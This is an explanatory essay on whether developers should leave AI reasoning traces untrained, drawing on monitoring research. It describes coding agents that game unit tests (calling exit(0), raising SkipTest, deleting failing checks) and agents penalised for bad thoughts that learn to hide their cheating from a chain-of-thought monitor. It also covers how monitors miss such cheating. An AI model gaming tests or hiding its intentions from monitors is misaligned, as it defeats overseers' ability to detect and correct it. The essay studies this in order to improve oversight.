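# Leaving AI reasoning traces untrained: what it costs and whether better monitoring is worth it

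## What it means to leave a model's reasoning untrained

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace (here, "trace"). On a maths problem, the model might use the trace to try a solution, check it, find a mistake and try again. When the model works as an agent, for example to repair software, it alternates between writing in the trace and running commands or editing files. Models that reason this way do much better on hard problems. Because most traces are in ordinary language, developers can also search them for signs that the model is cheating on its task or deceiving its users.

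To protect that second use, some developers avoid rewarding or penalising the text of the trace. They fear that a model which loses points for writing down a plan to cheat will learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. The drawbacks are that traces stay long and sometimes hard to follow, they can contain upsetting or dangerous material, and companies often keep them from users. The choice at issue is whether to leave the trace alone or train it to be, say, shorter or more polite, not whether to keep it.

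### How a model learns to reason

Before reasoning models, people got a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to "think step by step". That text was ordinary output, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that it had to follow the same rules on helpfulness and harmlessness as everything else the chatbot wrote. Reasoning models learn to produce their traces through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

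*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of this. The Chinese lab trained R1-Zero from a base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. Simple rules scored the attempts by comparing maths answers with the known ones and running code against test cases. A score like this, which depends only on the final answer or the result of the model's actions, is called an outcome reward. A second, equally weighted reward went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

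The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. If r is an attempt's reward, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 have the correct format. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much a single step can change the model. It acts on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, and on hard problems most of those tokens are in the trace.

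An outcome reward changes the trace a great deal. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and exploring of alternatives, although no reward directly favoured length or checking. Attempts with those features presumably reached the right answer more often, so training reinforced them.

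An untrained reasoning trace is one that no reward or penalty scores directly. The word "untrained" is slightly misleading, because training still selects heavily for traces that lead to rewarded answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares these traces to activations, the numbers a model computes inside the network on the way to each token. Developers do not grade activations either, yet training optimises them for their contribution to the result. Because neither is graded directly, both can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

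### Why the traces come out in human language

Nothing in an outcome reward asks for English. The usual explanation starts with pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to continue human text. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give the example of a coding agent that must make some tests pass. It can write a genuine fix, or it can use a hack that makes the tests pass trivially. If the trace already contains a sentence about skipping the tests, the hack becomes the more natural continuation:

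p(hack | trace) > p(genuine fix | trace)

Writing a plan in plain words makes the model more likely to carry it out. If the action then earns a reward, training reinforces both the plan and the action. Reasoning in human language is useful to the model because its weights already handle human language well.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that nearly all leading models need to think out loud on hard tasks because of their architecture. These models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the trace, which works as a kind of scratch memory. On easier tasks, models only tend to think out loud, and Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies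 on this tendency much less robust.

Neither argument guarantees readable text. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution.

### Direct pressure and spillover

A customer writes to an airline's chatbot for the fourth time about a lost bag. In its reasoning trace, the chatbot remarks that the customer is being tiresome, but its reply is courteous. If the developer has a grader read the trace and deduct points for the remark, that is direct pressure, meaning a training score computed from the trace itself. If the grader instead sees only replies and deducts points for rude ones, the remarks in the trace may still fade. This effect, called spillover, can occur because the same weights produce both the trace and the reply.

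DeepSeek-AI applied direct pressure to the reasoning trace when it built R1, the successor to R1-Zero. To stop the trace from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the target language. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. The lab also graded the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness, but it graded only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. R1's trace is therefore shaped, meaning that its developer trained it to have some property. R1-Zero's trace was close to untrained, except for the rule about markers.

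*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes for spillover. The first is through shared weights. The second is through the order of the text. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a polite trace makes a polite reply more likely, and rewarding the reply also reinforces the politeness in the trace. In the paper's experiments with small models, spillover occurred in every environment tested.

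Training pressure can reach the traces in other ways. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concerns an error at OpenAI, where the models that graded some training attempts could see the traces. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for several of its models. The same review notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, so a new model may inherit the effects of any pressure on the older model's traces. Baker and colleagues mention a subtler pressure. If engineers fix only the loopholes that a trace reader has flagged, cheating that leaves no sign in the trace survives and can gradually spread. "Untrained" is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer may not know how much pressure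 a model's traces have been under.

### What a monitor needs from a trace

A monitor is a model, or much less often a person, that reads an agent's traces, actions or both to detect misbehaviour. Its recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that it flags. Baker and colleagues measured recall of 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and 95% for one that also saw the traces. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a useless monitor that flagged everything would still score 100%.

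OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It depends on both how easy the agent's reasoning is to follow and how well the monitor can interpret it.

Faithfulness is harder to pin down. In the common strict sense, a trace is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Baker and colleagues object that only the complete set of activations could do that, and that nobody knows how to establish what the true process was. They propose something narrower. Let v be a property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, and let z be the trace. Then z is faithful with respect to v if it contains all the information needed to predict v. In statistical terms z is a sufficient statistic for v, so that

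P(v | z, h) = P(v | z)

where h stands for everything else going on inside the model. Once someone has the trace, more knowledge of the internals would not improve the prediction.

Under this definition, a trace can omit a lot and still be faithful. Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the day of the week for any date. Its full trace is "The tests only use three dates. I'll return those three answers." This is a badly incomplete account of the computation, since it doesn't explain how the agent found the tests, whether it considered a real solution, or why it gave up on one. But if v is "the agent gamed the tests", the trace is faithful, because a monitor that reads it will correctly conclude v. If v is instead "the agent gamed the tests because the user had told it to hurry", the same trace is unfaithful, since no reader could tell that from it.

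A trace must contain the information a monitor needs, and it must also be legible, meaning that this particular monitor can understand it. Baker and colleagues illustrate the combinations of these two properties with a model that compares two applicants, Sally and Tim. The model rates Sally as better qualified but recommends Tim because of a bias against women. The monitor in the example reads only English.

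- If the trace gives the real reason in English, the monitor catches the bias.
- If it gives the real reason in French, the trace is faithful but illegible to this monitor, and a bilingual one would have succeeded.
- If it hides the real reason in the first letters of successive lines, under a respectable English argument for Tim, the trace is faithful and also obfuscating, because the surface text pushes the monitor towards the wrong conclusion.
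- If the real reason appears nowhere, no monitor can recover it from the trace.

The last three can look alike from outside. If a monitor succeeds, the trace must have been faithful with respect to v and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the trace was not legible to the first. If every monitor fails, nobody can be sure whether the trace lacked the information or the monitors couldn't read it.

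Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness more strictly in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They require a reasoning step's content to be present in the model's activations and to help cause the output. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave causation out. In their view, a trace that correctly describes reasoning done elsewhere in the network is good enough for a monitor. The disagreement matters more for steering a model by editing its trace than for catching it cheating.

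Li and colleagues are persuasive on a different point, that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other. They gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury's verdict on the analysis matched the human label in 42% of 59 held-out cases, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched in 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a false claim that embedded null characters would cause a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury had all the relevant information but was not capable enough to use it.

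In a second study the same team had a monitor detect whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor did so correctly, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace added no measurable benefit. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make this comparison the last of five linked conditions. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be in readable language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must improve on monitoring actions alone. Leaving traces untrained is mainly an attempt to protect the second and third conditions, and it helps only if the others hold too.

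### The monitorability tax and what it includes

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues introduced the phrase "monitorability tax" for any disadvantage a developer accepts to keep its agents monitorable, such as slightly weaker models or more expensive inference (running a trained model). They cited a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues that used "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers train it to follow human preferences.

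In December 2025 OpenAI used "monitorability tax" more narrowly. Its researchers found that a smaller model, allowed to reason for longer, could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The tax was the extra inference compute and a small loss of capability. A developer could face this choice between model size and reasoning time without considering training on traces. Judging a policy of leaving traces untrained requires the broader sense, so from here on "monitorability tax" means the extra expense and any loss of performance or product quality that a developer accepts to keep traces useful for monitoring.

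Five costs are at issue.

- Untrained traces can run longer than the task requires, and someone pays for every token and waits for it.
- They can contain disturbing or unsafe text, for instance details about a dangerous chemical that the model then declines to give in its answer.
- Traces that change language or double back on themselves confuse the people who read them.
- A company that will not clean up its traces has a reason to withhold them, as OpenAI did with o1, its first reasoning model, and users then lose sight of how the model reached its answer.
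- The developer forgoes whatever training on the trace would have achieved, which might include better performance and, as Korbak and colleagues allow, safer reasoning.

A developer can avoid some reasons for training the trace more easily than others. Baker and colleagues suggest that a second model could write a presentable summary for users, which would remove much of the need to make the trace presentable. They see no similar way to save tokens or improve capability without training the trace. Shaping the trace can also reduce performance, as R1's language reward did slightly.

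## The case for leaving reasoning untrained

In return for these costs, a developer hopes to catch more misbehaviour. The argument that this is a good exchange has four steps:

1. Reasoning models often write down an intention to misbehave, so a monitor that reads their traces catches more than one that sees only their actions.
2. A penalty on such statements can remove the words and leave much of the behaviour.
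3. Developers usually cannot tell when this has happened.
4. They should therefore keep the trace for observation and not train on it.

Baker and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested the first two steps in March 2025, but the idea is older. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled similar internal speculation from 2023 or before. Both remarks appear in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), an essay by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz that makes the argument in its most uncompromising form. Kokotajlo also co-wrote the July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

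### Traces that give the plan away

While OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model and a weaker programmer, to monitor the new model's attempts at coding tasks. In each task, the model had to add a feature to a body of code so that all the unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) passed. The researchers told GPT-4o that each attempt was a student's work and asked it whether the student had tried to hack the tests.

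The model found two cheats that worked in almost every environment. One was to call `exit(0)`, which, because of a bug, ended the session before all the tests had run. The other was to raise `SkipTest`, which makes the testing software skip a test. Training reinforced both cheats until they turned up in nearly every environment. Each leaves a recognisable string in the code, so the team could search for the cheats and count how many the monitor had caught. They compared GPT-4o as the monitor with and without access to the traces, and tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini.

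| Monitor | What it saw | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `SkipTest` | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Traces and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traces and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that are correct. Here a flag counted as correct only if the string search had found one of the two cheats, so flagging any other genuine cheat lowered a monitor's measured precision. True precision is probably higher. The measured figures imply that for every 100 cheats, GPT-4o raised roughly 28 unmatched flags with the traces and 14 without them. Those extra flags are a modest drawback given that GPT-4o also caught 35 more cheats with the traces.

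The traces helped because they stated the plan more plainly than the code did. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only one function and that a real solution would be hard, so it could "fudge" the function to always return true. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the research for a wider audience, predicts that this gap will widen as agents take on bigger jobs. A reviewer would struggle to find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code but could easily spot a sentence in the trace describing it.

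The 95% figure comes from cheats that were easy to find. Human researchers noticed the `exit(0)` trick at the same time as the monitor. The monitor found `SkipTest` first, but the team thought people would probably have found it soon after. The monitor was arguably more useful for cheats that worked on only one or a few problems. It caught the model decompiling a reference solution that someone had left in the files by mistake, and reading the expected answers out of a test file while the program ran. In another case, the model wrote a fake version of pandas, a widely used data-analysis library, and deleted and replaced 19 other files. There is no recall figure for cheats like these, because no simple search finds them all. The team reported only that its researchers had come across few that the monitor missed.

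Some of the remaining errors look fixable. In the two misses that Baker and colleagues published, GPT-4o identified the suspicious code but misjudged it, in one case because the monitored model had also written some working code. A stricter prompt or a vote among several monitors might have caught both. Tricks that need little reasoning are a harder problem. Monitors that read traces were worse at catching special formatting or trigger phrases that fool a reward model (a model that scores answers during training).

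Models also reveal misbehavior in their reasoning traces on tasks other than coding. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models wrote "Let's sabotage", or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. They add that traces can show a model's goals before it does anything wrong, and can expose a faulty safety test, for example when the model remarks that it is probably being tested.

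### What a penalty on bad thoughts did

If a monitor can find bad intentions in the trace, an obvious next step is to train the model not to have them. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on the same kind of coding task. They deliberately made it possible for the agent to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if the finished code passed every test with the agent's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. The agent could still cheat in other ways, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the true amount of cheating may have been higher than they measured.

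The baseline agent earned its reward by passing the tests. It learned to cheat more and more often, and its traces openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces caught almost every case. A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its trace. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

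OpenAI published a trace from each agent. The baseline agent writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a short function, and then adds it. The penalised agent writes several paragraphs about whether a counter should go up when a new build starts, apparently looking for the bug. Its last line proposes a repair, "or test adapted to behavior". That phrase is the only hint of what it will do before it deletes the failing check.

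The way the reward is calculated makes this result unsurprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 attempts at one task include 2 genuine fixes, 4 cheats that the trace announces, 1 cheat with an innocent-looking trace and 9 failures. If only passing the tests counts, the 7 passing attempts each score 1, and the formula that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero gives each an advantage of about +1.13. With the penalty, the 4 open cheats score 0 and their advantage drops to −0.48, while the advantage of the genuine fixes and the silent cheat rises to +2.08. The penalty reinforces the silent cheat as much as each genuine fix because both pass the tests and neither triggers the monitor. OpenAI may have used a different algorithm, but any method that reinforces high-scoring attempts will tend to do the same. Which behaviour becomes more common then depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

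Baker and colleagues call the penalty a strict improvement early in training, because the penalised agent solved more tasks properly and cheated no more than the baseline. To make the comparison fair, they also used the monitor to filter the baseline's finished work. Each agent could produce up to 32 solutions to a task, and the researchers kept the first one that the monitor accepted. The penalised agent still did better at first. About a quarter of the way through training, though, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the filtered baseline's share stayed low.

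Filtering can take up to 32 times as much computation, and by the middle of training the monitor often rejected all 32 of the baseline agent's attempts, which would leave a customer with no solution. The developer would at least know that something was wrong. With the penalised agent, the filter accepted a solution every time but barely changed how often the result was a cheat.

It is unclear how far this result extends. Deleting a failing check takes hardly any planning, so the agent could do it without first writing about it. The monitor was also given only the traces, because Baker and colleagues wanted to study them in isolation. They accept that such crude cheats got past the monitor only because it had no access to the edits. The monitor also stayed the same throughout. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described the lesson as being about training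 against a static monitor, which leaves open how an agent would fare against one that kept improving.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can separate what a model writes from what it does. It is much weaker evidence that a model could hide a long and difficult plan, because the model might have to work through such a plan in its trace despite the penalty. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as larger models do more of their reasoning internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. Google has reported the same basic effect in a small training run with pressure on the traces, in which the share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

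### Why a developer might not notice

Baker and colleagues could see that the penalised agent was cheating because they had set up the opportunity to cheat and knew how to check for it. Ordinary training often has no such check. If a developer penalises bad thoughts and the monitor's flags become rare, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have only stopped writing about it, and the developer would see much the same thing in both cases.

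This matters most for the early phase, when the penalty only helped. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating in every environment could train on traces for a while and stop before the penalty began to do harm. Baker and colleagues accept that this would produce a more capable and equally safe model. They advise against relying on it because, as tasks become more varied and cheats more complex, there may be no measure that shows when to stop. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong pressure on the traces of frontier models (the most capable ones) and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

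### How strict the rule should be

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the method that produces it or the technique people use to inspect that method, because they need that technique to find out when something has gone wrong. In his view, any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one adds some pressure, and enough pressure will produce disguised traces.

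Taken literally, that would rule out fixing the flaws a monitor finds in training environments, which is one of the most useful things a developer can do with a monitor. When OpenAI's staff learned of the `exit(0)` and `SkipTest` cheats, they fixed the bugs that made them possible, and the rate of cheating dropped sharply. Mowshowitz recognises that indirect pressure is very hard to avoid. Google's policy seems more workable. According to the safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google uses what its monitors find to strengthen its training environments, but avoids training against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It also urges the rest of the industry to keep model reasoning transparent. Mowshowitz's impression is that practices like these have not applied enough pressure to do meaningful damage, although he thinks monitoring is getting harder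 for other reasons.

Korbak and colleagues are even more flexible. They ask developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety documents that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability declines during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. They do not ask for a ban on training the trace, and they think a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning directly if doing so made a model dramatically better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve traces as they are now might rule out better safety methods.

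The disagreement is partly about whether anyone will find a safe way to train traces. OpenAI presents its advice as provisional until researchers understand these pressures better. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) tests one candidate method, which uses no monitor and rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, and reports that monitoring improved. If that works in frontier models, it could weaken the broader case against training traces at all without undermining the case against penalising bad thoughts.

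Leaving traces untrained does not guarantee that they are honest. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic objected that people were treating the policy as a cure-all, when a sufficiently capable deceptive model could avoid revealing its deception. Korbak and colleagues, including Hubinger, make a similar point that when a model can do a task without thinking out loud, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is safe. The argument for leaving traces untrained is that it avoids teaching a model to hide things, but a model could still learn to do so in some other way.

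It is also unclear whether companies will keep paying to leave reasoning untrained. Mowshowitz thinks self-interest should do much to keep them paying, because customers would often pay several times as much for work that was 10% more reliable. He would rather have one reliable employee than three he had to watch. Yet in 2025 he did not think the danger was acute enough to justify large additional computing costs. He also noted that safe AI benefits people outside the company that pays for it, which tempts each company to spend too little. Kokotajlo, who was more pessimistic, expected researchers to find more efficient forms of reasoning that people could not read. He expected companies to adopt them for fear of falling behind, unless they coordinated with one another and with governments.

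### When abstaining pays for itself

A comparison of expected losses makes it easier to see how large a tax is worth paying. Suppose an agent carries out n runs and misbehaves in a share b of them. The monitor's recall is r, so n·b·(1 − r) cases get past it, and each of these costs L. Let the subscript u stand for a model with untrained traces and s for one with shaped traces, and let C be the total extra cost of leaving the traces untrained. Abstaining pays when

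n · L · [b_s(1 − r_s) − b_u(1 − r_u)] > C

Suppose a model with untrained reasoning traces misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and a monitor catches 95% of those runs. Over 100,000 runs, the monitor misses 500 cases. Now suppose that training on the traces halves the misbehaviour rate to 5%, but the monitor then catches only 5% of cases. Over the same number of runs, it misses 4,750. If each missed case costs $100, it is worth paying up to $425,000, or $4.25 a run, to leave the traces untrained.

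With the same numbers, flags would fall from 9.5% of runs to 0.25%. A developer who judged by the flags alone would conclude that training had removed 97% of the misbehaviour, when it had removed half.

This example overstates the benefit of untrained traces because its two recall figures are based on different experiments. Baker and colleagues got 95% from a monitor that saw traces and actions, and close to zero from one that saw only traces. A real monitor would normally see both. If shaping the trace merely made it useless, the monitor could still use the actions, which gave a recall of 60% in the frontier run. The table adds this case and one in which untrained traces are also useless.

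| Hypothetical case | Missed, untrained (10% misbehave) | Missed, shaped (5% misbehave) | Advantage of untrained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.95 untrained, 0.05 shaped | 0.5% | 4.75% | +4.25 |
| Recall 0.95 untrained, 0.60 shaped | 0.5% | 2% | +1.5 |
| Recall 0.60 for both | 4% | 2% | −2 |

In the second case, leaving traces untrained is still worthwhile if it costs less than $1.50 a run. Shaping the trace would let through as few cases only if it cut misbehaviour from 10% to 1.25%. In the third case, shaping is better even if leaving traces untrained costs nothing, because it reduces misbehaviour and the monitor was getting no useful information from the traces anyway. With the shaped model's figures from the second case, shaping becomes the better choice once recall on untrained traces drops below 80%.

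A monitor that reads the trace as well as the actions can catch fewer violations than one that sees only the actions, because a plausible trace can lead it to dismiss a correct suspicion. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), adding the full trace to the record of actions raised the share of violations that the monitor missed from 19% to 51%. A developer would need to measure recall with and without the trace for the particular model, monitor and task.

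The advantage also depends on how often the model misbehaves, and 10% is high for the best current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. If the untrained rate in the first case were 0.8% and shaping still halved it, the advantage would shrink from 4.25 percentage points to 0.34, and the most it would be worth paying would fall from $4.25 a run to $0.34. For a model that seldom cheats, the case for leaving reasoning untrained depends more on whether a single missed incident could be very expensive.

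The formula assumes that the monitor flags misbehaviour early enough for the developer to stop every flagged case before it does harm. It also ignores the burden of false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when misbehaviour is rare. If 0.8% of runs involved misbehaviour, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Korbak and colleagues note that this may be tolerable where the developer can easily ask the model to try again. False alarms would be harder to accept if a person had to investigate every flag.

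The formula probably understates the case for untrained traces because of two further simplifications. It treats every missed case as equally harmful, although a model that has learned to disguise its cheating may do more harm than one that cheats openly. It also counts a caught case only as one loss avoided, but in OpenAI's frontier run, catching a cheat led engineers to the bug behind it, and fixing the bug prevented the same cheat in later attempts.

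## The case for training reasoning to be clear and presentable

The policy of leaving traces untrained works only if they stay readable on their own, and they may not. Korbak and colleagues point out that before reasoning models, nearly all the training pressure on a chatbot came from text that people had written or judged. Outcome rewards aren't tied to human readers in this way, and earlier experiments found that they can make a language model drift away from legible English. A developer who scales up this kind of training without rewarding clarity could end up unable to read the traces, even after protecting them from every penalty.

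Beyond monitoring, a clear trace lets a user check how a model reached its answer and lets an auditor reconstruct a decision without depending on a second model's summary. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions a more self-interested motive for cleaning up traces, since companies may come under legal pressure to leave no incriminating reasoning visible.

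The most ambitious claim in favor of training traces, which predates reasoning models, is that it makes the model itself more capable and better aligned. If that is true, a company that leaves traces untrained gives up those improvements, even if nobody outside the company ever reads a trace.

### Rewarding sound steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared outcome supervision, which rewards correct final answers, with process supervision, which scores each step. They found that outcome supervision was an efficient way to get right answers, but that getting sound reasoning took process supervision or something close to it. Sound reasoning matters when readers can't easily check the answer, for instance when they need to see the sources behind a factual claim before relying on it.

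Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a stronger case. This OpenAI team had people label the steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written, stopping at the first mistake. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions went into training a process reward model, which estimates the probability p that each step is correct. The score of a whole solution is the product

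score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of ten steps scores 0.99, the whole solution scores about 0.90. If just one of those steps drops to 0.3, the solution's score falls to about 0.27.

Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one their process reward model scored highest. This picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of hard competition questions. On newer questions from American school exams and contests, the process reward model picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on outcomes. The researchers think it did better because an outcome label shows that a solution failed but not where.

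"Let's Verify Step by Step" also argued that process supervision is inherently safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model rewarded for outcomes may instead learn to exploit flaws in how those outcomes are measured. Since the safer method performed better too, the paper said it had a "negative alignment tax". Bowen Baker, one of the co-authors, was later first author of the OpenAI study that warned against penalising traces.

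The 2023 experiment doesn't conflict with that warning, because it used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. The model therefore had no opportunity to learn to hide anything. The experiment shows that step-by-step judgements are good for selecting answers, but it didn't test what happens to reasoning traces when those judgements are used as a training reward.

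The capability argument has also weakened since. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the lab avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, including process-based ones, because models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reached its high maths scores without such a model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. That factor could still be large, but the result suggests that any gap seen in practice between the two comes mostly from the algorithms.

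Few people ever supported process supervision on safety grounds. In an online discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, a Google DeepMind researcher who still favours the approach guessed that 5 to 10 of the thousands of people at the company had been keen on it for that reason.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

Cleaning up R1's reasoning traces had both benefits and drawbacks. R1-Zero mixed languages, probably because its base model had learned mostly from English and Chinese text. DeepSeek-AI gave R1 example traces to imitate before reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for keeping to one language.

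To make them, the lab collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces the same way, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", since users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mostly reflects the lab's own engineering.

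The lab published scores for several stages of R1's development. All are percentages except in the last row, which shows a win rate against another model.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after imitating the curated traces | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American maths contest) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
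| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| ArenaHard (general helpfulness) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek-AI blames the drop from 77.9 to 59.0 on the small number of curated examples, and later stages added other data and rewards, so the drop shouldn't be read as the effect of making reasoning readable. Only the language reward was tested separately, and it reduced performance slightly.

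*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the DeepSeek project developed, reports that an earlier version of the DeepSeek report was more optimistic and justified the curated traces by their readability and by better performance than R1-Zero. The stage scores support the performance claim for programming but not for maths or science. The finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two of the three maths and science tests in the table, but it was a much better product, and most companies would accept that trade. None of these benchmarks measures whether R1's tidier traces were as revealing as R1-Zero's.

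### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train for legibility directly. They first rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

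*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that outcome training can make traces easier to monitor, even without any reward for clarity. But allowing longer contexts in training could reduce the gains, and they were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Leading developers train on hard tasks with long traces, so they may benefit little.

To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large "prover", which writes solutions, and a small "verifier", which estimates whether each is correct. In each round, they trained the verifier on solutions they knew to be correct or incorrect, then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earned a high reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a high reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. They added the sneaky solutions to the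 next verifier's training so that it would learn to tell valid arguments from merely plausible ones.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall known as a "legibility tax". Training worked well with a verifier a thousandth the size of the prover but became unstable with one ten times smaller. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

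In this experiment, a solution is "legible" if a reader can tell whether it is right, even if it doesn't show how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the legibility tax by using one text both to find the solution and to make it checkable. They suggest leaving one model's reasoning unconstrained and training a second model to turn it into a proof that people can check, partly to avoid teaching a model to hide its intentions. This would help users check answers, but it is closer to leaving traces untrained than to an argument against that policy.

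### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

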